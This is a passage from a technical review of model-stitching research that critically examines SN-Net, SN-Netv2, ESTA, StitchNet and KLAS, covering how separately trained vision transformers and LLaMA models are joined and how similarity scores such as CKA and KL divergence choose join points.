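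For Swin and the ResNets, Pan and colleagues trained the anchors' weights at one tenth of the learning rate they used for the stitching layers. This should have kept the blocks closer to their original state, which makes these hybrids slightly better evidence of compatibility than the DeiT ones. The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved.

### Joins without full tuning

The most direct evidence about compatibility comes from hybrids that Pan and colleagues made with the calculated matrices and tested without any further training. Some of the DeiT hybrids did quite well, but others did badly, and accuracy jumped up and down as the size increased. Hybrids with random matrices in the same places did much worse. So in some places a linear map fitted to 100 unlabelled images was enough to make one DeiT model's features usable by another, even though the models had never been trained together.

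Regression can choose a poor matrix when a good one exists, so the bad joins do not show that the models were incompatible there. It minimizes the average difference between AM and B, regardless of which differences affect the target's answer. A large error does no harm if it has no effect on the later blocks' output, while a small error elsewhere can change the predicted class. Csiszárik and colleagues had found the same weakness in convolutional networks, where calculated matrices ruined performance at several layers. Training the matrices on the task usually restored performance, even with the blocks still frozen. As training improved the hybrid's answers, the fit to the target's own activations got worse.

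The calculation is still useful as a starting point for training. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random starts and 50 calculated ones. Some random starts led to poor solutions, while the calculated ones did consistently well. SN-Net also uses the calculation to initialize its stitching layers.

Pan and colleagues next trained only the stitching layers and left the anchors frozen, as in the test Lenc and Vedaldi introduced. This worked well for some hybrids, but full tuning was generally better, so they made it the default. They plot accuracy curves for both methods but don't list the values. At first sight, the DeiT models only partly pass the frozen test.

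But SN-Net's version of the test is stricter than the original. Lenc and Vedaldi could fit each stitching layer to a single join. In SN-Net, one matrix has to work for every join in its window, about three on average, and a matrix that suits one pair of cuts may not suit the next. Each matrix also gets only about two epochs of training, because 50 epochs are shared among 71 networks. Yang and colleagues trained DeRy's frozen hybrids for 100 epochs. Separate matrices with longer training would probably have made some of the failed joins work, but we can't tell how many.

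The effect of longer training suggests that late joins were the hardest. In the supplementary tests, many fully tuned hybrids performed well after 15 epochs. More training improved all of them, especially those close in size to their smaller anchor, which performed badly at first. Because every join goes from the small model to the large one, these hybrids switch models latest. This fits the earlier finding that joins near the input are easy. It may also mean that the small model has by then discarded details that the large model's last blocks rely on. If so, no matrix could recover them.

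### Testing the rules for where to join

Pan and colleagues also tested their rules about which joins to allow. Reversing the direction, so that a larger network feeds a smaller one, made accuracy less predictable, especially for joins from DeiT-B to DeiT-S. They point out that a large-to-small join has to map a wide vector to a narrower one. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 384 must discard at least half of the directions in the original space, and the target may need some of the lost features. They also note that networks conventionally get wider with depth, so small-to-large hybrids look more like normal designs. These results come from fully tuned hybrids, so they concern how easily the networks train rather than how useful their frozen features are. Other systems have found different effects of direction.

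To test nearest stitching, Pan and colleagues added hybrids that go straight from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-B and others that pass through all three models in turn. Both kinds worked, and their accuracies fell between those of the anchors. But most were no better than the nearest-stitching hybrids, and Pan and colleagues concluded that a large gap between anchors leads the stitching layers to worse solutions.

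This comparison was unfair to the longer jumps. Adding them raised the number of networks from 71 to 732, but the joint training still lasted 50 epochs. Each network was therefore trained for about 7% of a pass through ImageNet, compared with 70% in the standard setup. Pan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a much larger set of hybrids may be undertrained. The gap between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-B may also matter, but this experiment cannot separate the two causes. The rule also doesn't hold for every family. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that direct joins from Swin-Ti to Swin-B did better than joins between neighbors.

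The test of window size has a similar problem. With non-overlapping windows of two, three or four blocks, SN-Net produces 51, 75 or 99 networks. The three settings gave similar accuracy overall, but the four-block windows produced some clearly bad hybrids. Pan and colleagues attribute these to the greater difference between the representations that a stitching layer has to convert. This is plausible, because the cuts in a four-block window can be three positions apart. But each stitching layer's matrix also has to serve 16 different joins, and the hybrids could be bad because no single matrix suits them all. Testing the effect of distance alone would require giving every join its own stitching layer.

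Even so, the bad hybrids show that full tuning on this schedule can't make every arrangement of trained blocks work, though it can fix a lot. Training could change all their weights for the full 50 epochs and still did not repair them.

### How much the pretrained weights matter

When Pan and colleagues started the whole system from random weights, training failed within 10 epochs. They conclude that pretrained anchors remove many of the difficulties of joint training, such as interference among the hybrids.

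This shows that SN-Net's training method depends on trained blocks. It is weaker evidence that the blocks have to match, because training 71 overlapping networks from random weights is hard for reasons unrelated to stitching. Systems that do train many sizes together from scratch use special techniques and far more computation. A better control would have used trained anchors that were less alike, for example by including a DeiT-S trained on different images. If networks stitched from them had tuned just as easily, the similarity of the original anchors could not have mattered much.

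The separately trained networks give a better idea of how useful the trained blocks are. Each was trained from random weights for 300 epochs. The SN-Net hybrid with six DeiT-Ti and six DeiT-S blocks came within 1.7 points of its separately trained counterpart, though joint training sampled it for less than one epoch. The blocks were clearly an excellent starting point, although the anchors they came from had already been trained for 300 epochs each.

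Pan and colleagues also compared stitching with deleting blocks from a large network, a simpler way to get a smaller one. They trained a DeiT-B with blocks skipped at random so that it would tolerate losing some. The full network reached 81.4% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% without the first six blocks, barely above guessing among 1,000 classes, and to 52.7% without the last six. With every other block removed, it reached 72.7% using 8.9 billion FLOPs. An SN-Net hybrid reached 72.6% using 2.1 billion.

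The comparison favors SN-Net, because its hybrids had 50 epochs of joint training and the shortened DeiT-B had none after the deletion. Still, DeiT-B can lose half its blocks, spread evenly through its depth, and stay above 70% with no stitching layer. Its neighboring blocks must therefore work with quite similar representations, which is the assumption behind SN-Net's sliding windows. Deleting the first six blocks breaks that continuity, because the seventh then receives image patches that no earlier block has processed.

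### What smooth interpolation shows

Pan and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from one anchor to the next as interpolation. Some of the curve's smoothness comes from how the hybrids are built, which makes it weaker evidence that the anchors' representations already matched. Moving the join one position earlier replaces one small block with a large one and leaves the rest of the hybrid almost unchanged, so neighboring hybrids share most of their weights. Near the top of each size range, the join is also close to the input, where even untrained layers before the join lower accuracy only slightly.

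Hybrids joined halfway are a harder test, and their accuracy is above a straight line drawn between their anchors' accuracies at the same computation. The hybrid of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S scores 76.5%, compared with 74.9% on the line. The hybrid of DeiT-S and DeiT-B scores 81.5%, compared with 80.7%.

But a jointly tuned hybrid can score higher than both of its anchors. Shi, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Variable-sized Models via Learngene Pool*, ran the official SN-Net code on two much weaker models with six blocks each, one 192 numbers wide and the other 768. After joint training, the narrow model scored 54.4% and the wide one 68.0%. A hybrid with two narrow blocks and four wide ones scored 71.0%, with about 30% fewer parameters than the wide model. In a second experiment with nine-block models, the best hybrid beat the wide anchor by a similar margin, 72.2% to 69.1%.

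Swapping in a weaker front could hardly have raised the wide model's accuracy by three points if the weights had stayed fixed, so joint training must have produced most of that gain. The wide model itself may not have gained as much because of how networks were sampled during training. It was one of 18 networks in the six-block experiment, and none of the hybrids used its first block, so that block was trained only when the whole wide model was sampled. Whatever the exact cause, accuracy after joint tuning depends heavily on which weights are trained and how often, as well as on how well the anchors matched at the start.

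SN-Net's smooth curve may also be due in large part to its teacher, RegNetY-160, which gives every hybrid the same outputs to imitate. Shi and colleagues' system joins blocks from small models that had all learned from DeiT-B. Distillation during the joint tuning improved its hybrids substantially when the stitching layers started from least-squares matrices, but made little difference when they started from matrices learned during the earlier distillation. SN-Net uses both a least-squares start and a teacher, and its ablations do not include a run without the teacher.

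The two larger anchors lost little or no accuracy in joint training, which is a stronger sign that the models' representations were already compatible. After joint training, the same DeiT-S blocks work in the intact DeiT-S, in hybrids that begin in DeiT-Ti and in hybrids that end in DeiT-B. The intact DeiT-S is only 0.3 points less accurate than before, and DeiT-B is 0.1 points more accurate. So a short period of training was enough to find weights that work both in the original models and in hybrids joined only by linear maps. If the representations had been unrelated, the blocks would probably have needed larger changes, and the original models would have lost more accuracy.

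In *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones*, a follow-up paper, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the anchors' activation spaces "may not change significantly" when the joint training uses their original data. They offer this as an explanation of why the training is stable, not as a measurement. They also report that full tuning did not always give a smooth curve. When they joined DeiT3-S to the much larger DeiT3-L, some hybrids were less accurate than DeiT3-S alone despite using more computation. The smooth DeiT curve therefore shows that a modest amount of training could make those particular models, DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, compatible. The uneven results with frozen blocks are better evidence of how compatible they were beforehand, and suggest that the models matched well at some depths and less well at others.

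## Adapting stitched networks to new tasks

SN-Net's hybrids were trained and tested on ImageNet, the same dataset their anchors had already been trained on. Most people who download a pretrained vision model want it for something else, such as labelling every pixel of a scene or telling apart 200 species of bird. Two systems from the same laboratory, both first published in 2023, were meant to make stitching work for such tasks. Pan and colleagues designed SN-Netv2 for tasks that require a prediction at every point of an image. *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESTA, which mainly adapts hybrids to classification tasks with little training data.

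### What went wrong

The clearest failure came on ADE20K, a dataset of scene images with a class label for each pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region for each class by the number in either, then averages over the classes.

Pan and colleagues joined DeiT3-S to DeiT3-L, two models from a later version of the DeiT family. On ADE20K, DeiT3-S scored 45.5 when trained alone and 40.4 inside SN-Net. The hybrids beat the separately trained DeiT3-S only once they used about 171 billion FLOPs, over five times as many as DeiT3-S uses. DeiT3-L's score dropped much less, from 52.3 alone to 51.6 inside SN-Net.

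Their explanation is that on a new task, unlike on ImageNet, both anchors have to change while the stitching layers are still learning to convert between them.

He et al. found a related problem in training the weights that hybrids share. Each training step moves these weights in the direction that most reduces the current hybrid's loss. If the directions for two hybrids are more than 90° apart, a small step that lowers the loss of one raises the loss of the other. Among 32 hybrids of the image transformers ViT-Ti and ViT-S, such conflicts were more common on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, than on ImageNet. The conflicts were compared only at step 600, early in training, so they may have lessened later.

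### Joins in both directions

SN-Net allowed only small-to-large joins, which gave 13 networks for DeiT3-S and DeiT3-L, counting the anchors. SN-Netv2 also allows large-to-small joins and round trips. For example, a hybrid can begin in DeiT3-S, pass through a few blocks of DeiT3-L and return to DeiT3-S. The added joins raise the number to 134.

With the larger set, uniform sampling drew each anchor only once in 134 steps, and DeiT3-S fell 17.2 points below its stand-alone accuracy on ImageNet. SN-Netv2 therefore first picks a level of FLOPs and then a random network at that level. Few networks have FLOPs as low as DeiT3-S or as high as DeiT3-L, so this method draws each anchor about ten times as often.

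Pan and colleagues also compared the two stitching directions on ImageNet before any training of the hybrids, when the joins used only matrices calculated by least squares. Large-to-small hybrids did better at low FLOPs, and small-to-large hybrids did better at high FLOPs. The pattern remained after training, most clearly on ImageNet and ADE20K.

The depth of the join probably explains this better than its direction does. At low FLOPs, a small-to-large hybrid consists mostly of small blocks, so it switches models late, while a large-to-small hybrid has only a few large blocks, so it switches early. At high FLOPs the positions are reversed. In both cases, the hybrid that switches early performs better. Pan and colleagues suggest that early blocks detect general features that another network can easily use. As in earlier stitching experiments, though, a successful join near the input is weak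 evidence that the two models agree.

### A low-rank correction

SN-Net calculated a matrix M by least squares and then let training change every entry. SN-Netv2 freezes M and trains a small correction beside it. If A holds the source's activations, with one row for each image patch, the stitching layer's output is

AM + APQ.

If the source has width d₁ and the target has width d₂, P is a d₁ × r matrix and Q is an r × d₂ matrix, with r much smaller than either width. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune large models by training few parameters, uses the same form. P starts with random entries and Q with zeros, so the layer initially equals the least-squares map. If both started at zero, both their gradients would be zero and the correction would stay at zero.

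DeiT3-S has width 384 and DeiT3-L has width 1,024. For this pair r is 16, so M has 393,216 fixed entries, while P and Q together have 22,528 trainable entries. The correction PQ has rank at most 16, so for any given values of P and Q, activations in at least 368 of the 384 dimensions of the source's space pass through M alone.

Freezing M and training only a low-rank update should make training steadier because several hybrids share each stitching layer. A fully trainable matrix can shift to suit whichever hybrid was sampled last, while the blocks on both sides are also changing. With M frozen, the blocks can adapt to a nearly constant conversion. Pan and colleagues only speculate that the low-rank update stabilizes training, but their results fit that explanation. On ImageNet, where the anchors needed little change, the low-rank update did about as well as full training of the stitching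 layers. On ADE20K, removing it lowered the scores of both anchors in the DeiT3-S and DeiT3-L pair and made the curve for DeiT3-B and DeiT3-L highly unstable. On COCO-Stuff-10K, another segmentation dataset, the exact rank made little difference, but a full update worsened the results of hybrids above 250 billion FLOPs.

The restriction applies only to the stitching layers. SN-Netv2 still trains every weight in both anchors by default, so the blocks can adapt to M.

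### How much each change helped

The table gives mIoU on ADE20K for DeiT3-S and DeiT3-L as Pan and colleagues added the three changes one at a time. The first and last columns show results for the intact anchors.

| Billions of FLOPs | 34 | 88 | 143 | 198 | 253 | 308 | 363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SN-Net | 40.4 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| + two-way joins | 42.8 | 44.2 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
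| + sampling by FLOPs | 43.7 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| + low-rank correction | 45.6 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 51.4 |

The changes improved DeiT3-S, the small end of the range, by 5.2 points, enough to match its separately trained counterpart. From 253 billion FLOPs upward, the original SN-Net was still slightly better.

Rare sampling cannot have caused the original failure of DeiT3-S. SN-Net sampled DeiT3-S once in 13 steps, and the model improved by 2.4 points when two-way joins reduced this to once in 134. A more likely cause is that the hybrids used the small model only at the front, which probably also hurt DeiT-Ti on ImageNet. Two-way joins add hybrids that end in DeiT3-S, and these also train its later blocks.

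Training SN-Netv2 on ADE20K took 120 GPU-hours, compared with 249 for training the two anchors separately, and also produced all the intermediate sizes. But an existing model may be better for someone who needs only one intermediate size. DeiT3-B, trained alone, scored 48.6 with 108 billion FLOPs, while the hybrid scored 47.7 with 116 billion.

On COCO-Stuff-10K, the networks made from DeiT3-S and DeiT3-L scored from 40.1 to 48.2, slightly above the separately trained anchors' 39.6 and 47.8. Pan and colleagues also report results close to the anchors' for estimating depth in indoor photographs. Object detection went less well. DeiT3-L nearly matched its stand-alone score (51.2 against 51.9 average precision), but DeiT3-S fell from 46.6 to 42.9. Pan and colleagues suspect this is because the decoder, which turns the backbone's features into detections, is much larger, making it harder for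 it to work with hundreds of different backbones at once.

### ESTA: small changes to mostly frozen blocks

He and colleagues were more concerned with how much computation and storage adaptation requires. The obvious way to use SN-Net on a new task is to fine-tune each anchor, stitch and tune the hybrids, then test them all to find the ones worth keeping. This also requires storing a separate copy of all the weights for every task.

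ESTA adapts and stitches in one stage, and it freezes most of the weights. Suppose an attention layer multiplies its input x by W and adds a bias b. In hybrid s, the layer's output becomes

x(W + DU) + b + bₛ.

All the hybrids share the low-rank correction formed by D and U, while each hybrid s has its own bias vector bₛ. Each hybrid can therefore shift its activations without changing weights that the others use. The feed-forward layers stay fixed, and the stitching layers have the same form as in SN-Netv2 but a higher rank, equal to a quarter of the source's width.

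The separate biases added 1.4 million parameters and improved accuracy. Raising the rank of the shared correction until the parameter counts matched worked less well, as did giving every hybrid its own low-rank matrices.

For ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the savings over SN-Net were:

| | SN-Net | ESTA |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 124.2 million | 4.6 million |
| GPU-hours per task | 19.3 | 5.0 |
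| Training memory | 13.2 GB | 9.7 GB |

Since the anchors are mostly unchanged, an engineer can store them once and add a small set of new parameters for each task. Training memory falls by only about a quarter, presumably because training still requires storing the activations of the large blocks.

To choose which hybrids to keep, ESTA uses SNIP, a score from research on pruning that estimates from gradients how much a network's weights matter to its loss. Each time training samples a hybrid, ESTA updates a running average of its score:

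new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current score.

After a warm-up period, the method divides the range of FLOPs into about 15 intervals, picks one at random and is more likely to train the high-scoring hybrids within it. At the end, it keeps the top scorer in each interval without testing the rest. Most of these were among the best available for their FLOPs, and they were better than the best hybrids from uniform sampling. Part of this success may be self-fulfilling, because a hybrid with a high early score also gets more training.

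He and colleagues tested ESTA on 25 image classification tasks, 19 of which had only 800 training images each. It beat SN-Net across the tasks. On Stanford Cars, its hybrids ranged from 82.0% accuracy at 2.5 billion FLOPs to 87.9% at 16.6 billion. On several tasks, some hybrids beat separately fine-tuned anchors with similar FLOPs. The authors attribute this to the shared weights, which may prevent overfitting. The largest anchor also acts as a teacher for the hybrids during training, and an ablation shows that this helps, though less than the main changes do.

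In the most informative ablation, fine-tuning the anchors first, for 300 epochs in total, and then stitching them for another 100 gave worse results than ESTA's single stage of 100 epochs. He and colleagues conclude that the anchors had overfitted, since the pre-adapted version's test accuracy barely improved after epoch 50 even though its training loss was lower throughout. The loss curves support them. If the anchors had instead drifted apart and become harder to join, the training data should have been harder to fit as well.

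### Stitched LLaMA

ESTA's last experiment joined LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two language models from Meta's first LLaMA family. The smaller model supplied the first layers of each hybrid. ESTA tuned 40 hybrids for 10 epochs on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5, then compared them with Alpaca-LoRA 7B and 13B, which are the same two models with low-rank fine-tuning but no stitching.

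He et al. tested on Vicuna Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and reported answer quality relative to Alpaca-LoRA 7B. They don't name the person or model that graded the answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | 6.7 | 100% |
| Stitched LLaMA | 6.9 | 113% |
| Stitched LLaMA | 7.8 | 114% |
| Stitched LLaMA | 11.5 | 115% |
| Stitched LLaMA | 12.5 | 120% |
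| Stitched LLaMA | 13.0 | 123% |
| Alpaca-LoRA 13B | 13.0 | 123% |

Haoyu He and colleagues describe this as interpolation between the two models, and the scores do rise with size. But the first step adds only 0.2 billion parameters and raises the score by 13 points, more than half of the total improvement, while the next 4.6 billion parameters add two points. Nearly all the blocks of the 6.9-billion-parameter hybrid must come from LLaMA-7B, so the few layers taken from LLaMA-13B are an unlikely source of the first gain. The different training, with LLaMA-13B as a teacher, could explain much of it, and so could noise in the grading.

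The practical gain was also modest. In the examples that He and colleagues print, an 11-billion-parameter hybrid took 0.041 seconds per token, compared with 0.043 for Alpaca-LoRA 13B and 0.035 for the 7B model. But the experiment shows that hybrids of two separately trained language models can answer questions coherently after light tuning, which was new for a system of this kind.

### Does the least-squares map carry over?

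Neither paper directly tests whether a matrix fitted on one dataset works on another. By default, SN-Netv2 fits the matrix M on 100 training images, so on ADE20K it starts with a matrix fitted to ADE20K images. He et al. write that the least-squares start already works impressively well on new tasks, but they don't specify which images they used to fit it.

Both systems show that a map fitted to the anchors before adaptation stays useful afterward. SN-Netv2 keeps its map M fixed through 160,000 training steps on ADE20K, while every block changes, and needs only a rank-16 correction. This could mean that the anchors' features changed in compatible ways, or that training with M in place kept the blocks compatible with it. ESTA slightly favors the first explanation, because its blocks had much less freedom to adapt to the map. In ESTA, replacing full training of the stitching layers with low-rank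 corrections saved 2.4 million parameters and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The best evidence on how much retraining a new task demands comes from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues restricted SN-Netv2's blocks, too, to low-rank updates. On COCO-Stuff-10K, the hybrids' highest score fell from 48.2 to 45.8, while their lowest rose from 40.1 to 42.6. An intact DeiT3-L lost more than the best hybrids under the same restriction, dropping from 47.8 to 44.8. So most of the heavy retraining seems to be needed for the new task itself, and little of it for the joins.

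That is encouraging for compatibility, but the evidence has two limits. The anchors in each experiment came from one model family, and a stitching layer trained on a new task can improve the result by learning the task instead of converting features. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* addresses the second problem with a self-stitch control, which inserts the same layer into a single network to measure what the layer achieves by itself. Neither SN-Netv2 nor ESTA included this control.

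In later work, Sanyal and colleagues compare KLAS with ESTA on language models, but with the original SN-Net on ADE20K, where SN-Net was already known to be weak. *ReStNet* (2025) also adapts hybrids to new image datasets, but it uses CKA to choose where to join the networks and keeps the source network's blocks frozen during fine-tuning.

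## Choosing where to join by measuring similarity

SN-Net, SN-Netv2 and ESTA choose their joins by simple rules, such as keeping the two cuts at similar depths. These rules leave most possible joins untried. SN-Net, for example, uses only 68 of the 432 ways to feed a smaller DeiT model into a larger one. Training every hybrid to find the best would take more compute than the method saves, so several groups have looked for a similarity score that could identify good joins beforehand. Such a score would also be evidence about compatibility, because it would link a hybrid's success to something the two networks shared before any tuning. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* points out that there has been little research on which blocks can be stitched.

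### StitchNet: building a network by CKA

DeRy used CKA to group blocks before choosing among them. In *StitchNet*, Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues used CKA at every join and did no training. They cut five ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3-Small, ResNet-50 and VGG-16) into 48 blocks. Five of these blocks begin a network and five end one.

The search starts from an opening block and adds one block at a time, trying two candidates at each step. For each candidate, it runs the same 32 images through the hybrid built so far and through the candidate's own network up to the point where the candidate begins. The CKA between the two sets of activations measures how similar the block's new input would be to its usual input. The search multiplies these scores along the hybrid and drops any hybrid whose product is 0.5 or less. If a block passes, the system uses least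 squares to find a matrix for the join, as in SN-Net, and multiplies it into the block's first layer.

Because the scores multiply, a hybrid with more joins needs a higher score at each join to pass. Six joins that each score 0.9 give an overall score of 0.53, which passes, but seven give 0.48, which fails.

On a task of telling cats from dogs, the search produced 89 hybrids with accuracies from 67% to 95%. The best intact networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, scored 85%. The best hybrid beat both by ten points without any training. It has 8.0 million parameters and needs 2,841 million multiply-and-add operations per image, exactly the figures given for DenseNet-121. A smaller hybrid that reached 86% needs almost the same amount of computation as MobileNetV3-Small, which scored 78%. Each of these two hybrids may therefore be largely one parent with its layers refitted to 32 pictures of cats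 and dogs, which would explain the gains more simply than a lucky combination of blocks.

Refitting could help a great deal on such a narrow task. DenseNet-121's final classifier takes 1,024 features, but a least-squares map fitted to 32 images, with one feature vector each, can use at most 32 directions in that feature space. The classifier would therefore receive only combinations of features typical of cats and dogs. Teerapittayanon and colleagues attribute the gain to stitching the hybrids specifically for the task. A self-stitch control, with DenseNet-121 cut up and refitted to itself, would have shown how much of the gain depends on having a second network.

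The intact networks may also have been better than their measured scores. The evaluation counted ImageNet classes 151 to 250 as dogs, but the dog breeds continue to 268, and the omitted classes include pugs and poodles. If answers outside the chosen ranges counted as wrong, a network that correctly recognized a pug was marked wrong. A little ordinary training also does as well as stitching. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 on 320 images gave 97%.

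Seven of the 89 hybrids had an overall CKA score above 0.9, and Teerapittayanon and colleagues report that hybrids in this range were accurate. Some hybrids with low scores were accurate too. On a second task, recognizing diseases of bean leaves, the best hybrid had an overall score of only 0.59, not far above the cutoff. They conclude that CKA is useful for removing very poor matches. This is reasonable, but they never built the hybrids that the search rejected, so they could not show how bad those were.

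### The dispute over CKA

Pan et al. and later Sanyal et al. cite Csiszárik et al. as finding that CKA does not correlate with the accuracy of stitched networks. Csiszárik et al. tested a narrower case. They joined networks of the same design at the same layer and computed CKA after the stitching layer, between the converted activations and the target network's own. As they trained the stitching layer, CKA fell while the hybrid's performance rose.

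They also stitched a network to itself. They initialized the stitching layer to the identity, then trained it to reduce the CKA at the join while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Joins between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

So a network can work well on activations that score as rather unlike its own. But Csiszárik and colleagues compared different conversions at a single join. They did not test whether similarity can help an engineer choose between joins before any conversion exists, which is how StitchNet uses CKA. Their summary, that similarity scores are "not necessarily indicative" of how a stitched network performs, is milder than the later citations of it. StitchNet's results broadly fit this summary, since a high CKA was a good sign but a lower one was not very informative.

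CKA may also be less reliable for transformers, which make up most of the systems that engineers now want to stitch. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test with ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. CKA picked the corresponding layer 96% of the time for the ResNets but only 35% of the time for the transformers, where guessing would give 8%.

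Balogh and Jelasity mainly questioned the use of stitching itself as a measure of similarity. They compared matrices calculated by least squares ("direct matching") with matrices trained on the task ("task loss matching"), keeping the blocks frozen. The trained matrices let even very distant layers work together. With these matrices, a layer in a single transformer scored highest with itself only 24% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to tell the converted activations from those the target normally receives, and in most cases the detectors separated the two completely. The trained matrices were producing unusual inputs that happened to lead to the right answers.

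They therefore recommend direct matching for measuring similarity and warn that the success of systems such as SN-Net does not necessarily come from similar representations. (Sanyal and colleagues cite the paper as favoring task loss matching, but it concludes the opposite.) If training a single matrix can make most pairs of layers work, their similarity before training will have only a limited effect on accuracy afterward. Full tuning should weaken this effect further.

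### How KLAS scores a join

Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless looked for a score that predicts accuracy after tuning. Their system, KLAS, compares blocks by how well the activations after each one support the same classifications.

KLAS attaches a linear probe to every block of every anchor. A probe is a one-layer classifier that predicts the image's class from that block's activations alone. The probes train for about four epochs while the anchors stay frozen. Training all 24 probes for Swin-B took a quarter of a GPU-day. Each trained probe then gives a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

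To compare two probes, KLAS uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If one probe gives class c the probability p_c and the other gives it q_c, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c),

summed over the classes. It is zero when the probes agree exactly and grows as they disagree. KLAS averages it over a set of images. If P_i is the output of the probe on source block i, and Q_j the output of the probe on target block j, the score for joining the two is

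Γ(i, j) = average D(P_i‖Q_j) / average D(Q_j‖Q_{j+1}).

Lower values are better. The top line is the distance between the two networks at the join. The bottom line is how much the target's next block normally changes the prediction. That block is the first to receive the converted activations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two classes and one image, a cat. The source probe gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the target probe gives it 0.7, so the distance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. If the target's next block raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the denominator is about 0.154 and the score is 0.15. If that block raises it only to 0.75, the denominator is about 0.006 and the score is 3.5. The distance between the networks is the same in both cases, but KLAS ranks the first join much higher because the block after it changes the prediction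 more. The first join would still rank higher if its distance were ten times as large.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that a block that changes its input a great deal can absorb a mismatch at the join. This is plausible, but such a block might instead depend more heavily on receiving the features it was trained on. In their test, choosing joins by distance alone did worse than SN-Net's rules for both DeiT and Swin, but that version also dropped another part of KLAS. The full system divides the range of FLOPs into intervals (20 for Swin), keeps the join with the lowest score in each, and adds any others within 5% of that score. Choosing the lowest distances overall could leave parts of the range almost empty, so the test can't separate the benefit of the intervals from that of accounting for how much a block changes its input. Varying the 5% margin from 1% to 10%, or using as few as ten intervals,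 hardly changed the results.

The argument for the bottom line partly rests on the claim that no hybrid ending in the target can be more accurate than the target itself. SN-Net's hybrid of three DeiT-S and nine DeiT-B blocks had already exceeded this bound by a tenth of a point. The difference is too small to matter in practice, and Γ could still be a good score without the bound, but no such bound can hold in general once tuning can change the target's weights.

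### Far and near anchors

Before it chooses blocks, KLAS has to choose which anchors to join. It compares their final predictions, again by average KL divergence.

| Pair of anchors | Divergence, DeiT | Divergence, Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny and small | 0.00041 | 0.00270 |
| Small and base | 0.00025 | 0.00463 |
| Tiny and base | 0.00056 | 0.00024 |

(The values are so small that the calculation probably also averages over the 1,000 classes, which would not affect the ranking.)

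For Swin, the smallest and largest models are far more similar to each other than either is to the middle one. Joining Swin-Ti directly to Swin-B worked better than SN-Net's joins between neighboring sizes, by up to 0.9 points at the same FLOPs. For DeiT, the tiny and base models form the least similar of the three pairs, and joining them directly gave worse hybrids than joining neighbors.

The divergence correctly indicated which sizes to join in both families, while SN-Net's rule about neighboring sizes failed in one. But two families are a small test, and KLAS did not apply its rule quite the same way to both. It used only the pair with the lowest divergence for Swin, but the two lowest for DeiT. Joining only DeiT-S and DeiT-B would have left nothing between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, so someone still has to decide how many pairs to keep.

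Some of the 0.9 points may also come from extra training. There seem to have been 18 direct Swin joins, because the overlaps that Sanyal and colleagues report with that set are all multiples of one eighteenth, while SN-Net has 38 neighboring joins for Swin. Both sets had 50 epochs of joint training, so each direct hybrid would have had about twice as many steps. If there were also fewer direct hybrids for DeiT, they did worse despite more training for each, which makes the DeiT result more convincing. That would support Pan and colleagues' view that the gap between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-B is a real obstacle, which their own crowded experiment with 732 networks could not establish.

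### Recovering the good joins

Sanyal and colleagues next checked which scores would have identified the successful Swin-Ti to Swin-B joins. They also tuned the hybrids selected with each score and measured the area under the accuracy-FLOPs curve.

| Method of choosing joins | Share of the Swin-Ti to Swin-B set recovered | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 5.5% | 0.8124 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.2% | 0.8023 |
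| Mean squared error | 27.8% | 0.7564 |
| Direct matching | 33.3% | 0.7642 |
| SN-Net's rules | 61.1% | 0.8345 |
| KLAS (KL divergence) | 88.9% | 0.8950 |

The figures of 5.5% and 88.9% measure how far each score reproduces SN-Net's rule for blocks, which pairs those at similar relative depths. Sanyal and colleagues applied that rule to Swin-Ti and Swin-B to make the set of joins to be recovered, so the set was not a list of the best joins. KL divergence was bound to do fairly well because it is generally lowest between blocks at similar depths, as their heat maps show.

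Scores that recovered more of the set did not reliably lead to better hybrids, either. CKA recovered only one join in 18, yet its hybrids had a larger area than those from the three scores just below it in the table, which recovered four to six times as many joins. Direct matching, the method Balogh and Jelasity recommend for measuring similarity, was one of the worst methods for finding hybrids that would tune well. The cross-entropy baseline is too weak to be a useful comparison, because its formula in the appendix depends only on the source block and so cannot compare target blocks.

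The areas are a better test because they come from hybrids that were tuned. KLAS raised the area from SN-Net's 0.8345 to 0.8950. When Sanyal and colleagues restricted KLAS to SN-Net's anchors, so that it chose only the blocks, its area was 0.842, against 0.835 for SN-Net. So nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from joining Swin-Ti directly to Swin-B. With the anchors fixed, the two methods shared 28 of 38 joins. For DeiT, they shared 40 of about 67, and the area rose from 0.731 to 0.743.

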